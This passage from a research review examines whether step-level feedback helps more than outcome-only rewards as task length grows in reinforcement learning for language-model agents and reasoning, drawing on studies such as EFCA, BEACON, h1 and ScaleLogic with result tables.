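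The groups differed in more than length, however. For the prompted models and PPO, the success rates on the longest tasks are identical to those that *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) lists for a single type of task, picking up two objects and putting them in place. The longest group therefore appears to consist of that type, which may be harder to learn for reasons other than the number of actions.

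Huo and colleagues' own method, EFCA, uses the environment's replies to help adjust each action's share of the final reward. A reply such as "You pick up" counts in an action's favour, and "Nothing happens" counts against it. A series of actions without progress also counts against the latest one. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, EFCA succeeded on 95.3% of ALFWorld tasks and 75.9% of tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop. GraphGPO, which derives credit for actions from successful attempts, scored 92.7% and 78.7%. Step feedback was thus slightly better in ALFWorld and slightly worse in WebShop, and results with a 7-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern.

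Many of the scores for competing methods in this comparison come from earlier papers, so the methods may have used different amounts of training compute. Scores for the same method can also differ between papers by more than the gains those papers report. For GRPO on WebShop with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues report a success rate of 56.8%, while Huo and colleagues report 71.4%. Zhang surveys 69 papers on credit assignment and deliberately does not rank their methods by reported results.

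### Experiments that vary the length

Theories differ on how quickly the advantage of step feedback should grow. In Emadi's theory, the minimum number of verdicts grows exponentially with the distance from the answer. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) instead predicts that outcome supervision needs about *n*/ln *n* times as many examples as process supervision for a chain of *n* steps, or 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times for 100.

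Testing these predictions would require varying both the length of the chain and the amount of step feedback. Emadi defines a suitable scale for the feedback, in which the learner gets a label every *k* steps. Nearly every step has a label when *k* = 1, and no step has one once *k* reaches the length of the chain. Length should be measured by the number of steps a task requires, not the number the model takes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a 20-operation task into an 80-operation one, so a long record is often a result of errors rather than their cause.

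Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, controlled solution length most directly. Their tasks had the same decision rules and required the same kind of reasoning, but differed in how many actions a solution took. They included Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation, and the main model was Qwen3-1.7B, according to the research index LabIndex. Greater length alone made training severely unstable. Letting one action combine several steps, or dividing the goal into subgoals, made training more stable and improved the agents' performance. Agents trained on these shorter versions also handled longer tasks better.

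This is strong evidence that length itself causes problems in training, but weaker evidence for step feedback, because combined actions reduce the number of decisions without adding feedback. Subgoals can provide earlier feedback if reaching one earns a reward, but they also make the task shorter. Kim and colleagues attribute the instability to difficulties with exploration and credit assignment.

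Unstable training is not enough to identify its cause. *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) reports a similar collapse with REINFORCE++, a method that gives each token the sum of the rewards that follow it. The method was competitive on mathematics and programming, but its success rate in WebShop fell from 32.7% to zero within 80 updates. The paper attributes this to variance that grows exponentially with length. But if the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, every token gets that same reward however long the chain is, so that explanation does not account for the collapse.

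### Reaching longer chains with outcome rewards

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on longer chains without step feedback. They linked grade-school problems so that each answer became a number in the next problem. For instance, a babysitter's earnings in the first problem might determine the price of a wallet in the second. The model received a reward only if the last answer was right. Training moved from single problems to chains of two, three, four and then five, with 200 updates at each length. The other versions in the table used the same amount of compute.

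| Linked problems | Before training | Trained on single problems | Trained on chains of five | Trained on all lengths mixed | Trained on gradually longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8% | 86.8% | 82.7% | 82.8% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 35.1% | 37.1% | 43.4% | 12.7% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 21.4% | 20.4% | 2.0% | 36.4% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 3.2% | 0.5% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 3.9% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 9.8% |
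| 8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% |

Gradually increasing the chain length, a method called a curriculum, worked far better than training only on the longest chains. The trained model also solved some chains of eight, a length not used in training. On chains of six to eight, the gain remained when each model had 128 attempts per problem, so training had done more than make the model reach the same solutions more often.

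Motwani and colleagues attribute the result to the number of successful attempts. The ratio of useful signal to noise in an update grows in proportion to *N* · *s*, where *N* is the number of attempts and *s* is the chance that the whole chain is right. With 80% accuracy per step, *s* is 11% for 10 steps but 1 in 70,000 for 50. Training at full length therefore needs exponentially more attempts as the chain grows. A curriculum adds a new step only when the model is reliable on the earlier ones, so the required number of attempts grows in proportion to the length. They prove that rewarding every step gives the same proportional growth in a simplified model, but their main experiments use only outcome rewards.

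In that simplified model, chains are brittle, so outcome feedback stops being useful when successes become too rare. The experiment only partly fits this account. Before training, the model solved 3.6% of the longest chains, so 56% of groups of 16 attempts would have contained no success. But with mixed lengths, accuracy on chains of two fell from 35.1% to 12.7%, even though the training set included many chains the model could already solve. Something other than a shortage of successes must have gone wrong in that training.

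Mixed lengths worked much better in another outcome-only study. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B a set of facts and rules, such as "if Alice is a cat, then Alice is a mammal", and four statements, exactly one of which followed from the facts. The wrong options had similar proofs with one broken link, so the model could not easily find the answer without following the proofs. Their system, ScaleLogic, controls the proof's depth separately from the kind of logic it uses.

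They counted the training updates needed to reach 90% accuracy for each depth *D*. The number grew in proportion to a power of *D*, from *D*^1.05 for simple "if-then" rules to *D*^2.60 for the richest logic, and a power fitted the results better than an exponential in every setting. For rules that combine several conditions, the training examples made a large difference:

| Training examples | Power of *D* | Extra updates when depth doubles |
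|---|---|---|
| Gradually deeper proofs | 1.33 | 2.5 times as many |
| All depths mixed | 1.70 | 3.2 times as many |
| Greatest depth only | 2.36 | 5.1 times as many |

Even without any shallow examples, the number of updates needed did not grow exponentially over the depths tested. This does not contradict Emadi's theorem, because the model has access to the steps and, as in Ran-Milo and colleagues' task, can apply the same rules at every depth. The result shows that outcome supervision need not require exponentially more updates as reasoning gets deeper. Total compute grew faster than the number of updates, because deeper proofs also require longer responses.

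Agents also seem to benefit from starting with short tasks. *Long-MDR* (2026) trained research agents with a small limit on the number of tool calls and raised it to 75 as they improved. One version trained with the full limit from the start had similar validation scores early on, but its scores then declined.

*Agentic ESOpt* (2026) makes a small change to the model's parameters, runs complete attempts with the changed model and judges the change by the final results, without assigning credit to individual actions. As Sudoku puzzles required more moves, agents trained with GRPO took more unnecessary turns, while those trained with this method stayed close to the minimum. The paper presents this result as consistent with its explanation but not as a complete causal proof.

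### Poor credit assignment or too few successes

Training on outcomes can fail on a long task even when the evidence about each step is clear. If every attempt in a group fails, GRPO provides no learning signal. Step feedback, subgoals and curricula can each solve this problem as well as improve credit assignment, so a gain from one of them does not show which problem it solved. For example, a model that gets each decision right 95% of the time would complete 50 decisions without an error in 8% of attempts. Combining actions to reduce the task to ten equally difficult decisions would raise the success rate to 60%, but it would also bring every decision much closer to the result.

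In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled attempts by a 1.5-billion-parameter model at several long agent tasks and found that 96.5% failed and 85.6% of groups had no successes. Yet 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts gave some useful information, such as whether the agent had made progress. Their method scores actions using a list of criteria that a language model writes before training. When a group has no successes, the model learns mainly from these scores. GRPO has no signal to learn from in such groups, so an improvement over it there comes from having any signal at all.

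The BEACON study measured the two problems separately. During training with GRPO, fewer than 27% of attempts succeeded, while another 39% to 47% reached a milestone but ultimately failed. The share of repeated actions that received credit in some attempts and blame in others peaked above 40%. This share may overstate the problem, because even a sound action will precede some failures, and more attempts can average out this noise.

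One variant of BEACON gave every action on the way to a milestone the same reward. Its success rate was 71.8%, no better than GRPO's 72.8%, and Wang and colleagues conclude that equal credit hides which actions matter. But BEACON subtracts the average reward per action among attempts that reached the same milestone. When all these rewards are equal, the difference is always zero, so this variant had almost no step feedback left and does not separate the problems. Another version used milestones but ignored the final result. It succeeded on only 23.4% of ALFWorld tasks, so step feedback could not replace the outcome there. In WebShop, the same version reached 67.9%, compared with 56.8% for GRPO.

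EFCA is a cleaner test of credit assignment. Like TASPO, it only adjusts existing rewards, so its gains must come from distributing them better. But Huo and colleagues' main results do not show whether the gains grow with the length of the reasoning chain.

ScaleLogic nearly removes the shortage of successes by giving the model four options. A model that guesses is right a quarter of the time, so all 16 guesses in a group would be wrong only about 1% of the time. Some of the rewards go to bad reasoning, which makes credit assignment harder. Outcome supervision still worked, but the amount of training it needed grew as a power of the depth. Repeating the experiment with reliable step feedback would show how much of that training is needed because of poor credit assignment. For other tasks, researchers could adjust the difficulty of each step so that longer and shorter tasks begin with the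 same success rate.

### Does the advantage grow with length?

| Study | Step feedback | Lengths compared | Does its advantage grow with length? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Human solutions and step labels | About six steps, not separated by length | Cannot tell |
| Lightman and colleagues | Human step labels | Competition problems, not separated by length | Cannot tell; tests selection, not training |
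| DeepSeek-R1 | None in the main training | Up to tens of thousands of tokens | Cannot tell; no matching run with step feedback |
| Palandye and colleagues | Match with reference calculations | 2 to 11 steps, combined | Cannot tell; one score per chain |
| BEACON, by Wang and colleagues | Milestones | Shortest solution from under 5 to over 7 actions | Yes in percentage points, but not clearly as a share of failures; task type also differs |
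| EFCA, by Huo and colleagues | Replies from the environment | Up to 50 actions, not separated by length | Cannot tell |
| TRCA, by Zhang and colleagues | Criteria written before training | Several long tasks, not separated by length | Cannot tell |
| Controlled length, by Kim and colleagues | Subgoals, alongside combined actions | Same rules, different numbers of actions | Cannot tell; length harms training, but the remedies also shorten the task |
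| h1, by Motwani and colleagues | None | One to eight linked problems | Cannot tell; a curriculum helps without step feedback |
| ScaleLogic, by Wang and colleagues | None | Controlled proof depth | Cannot tell; the cost of outcome supervision grows as a power of depth |
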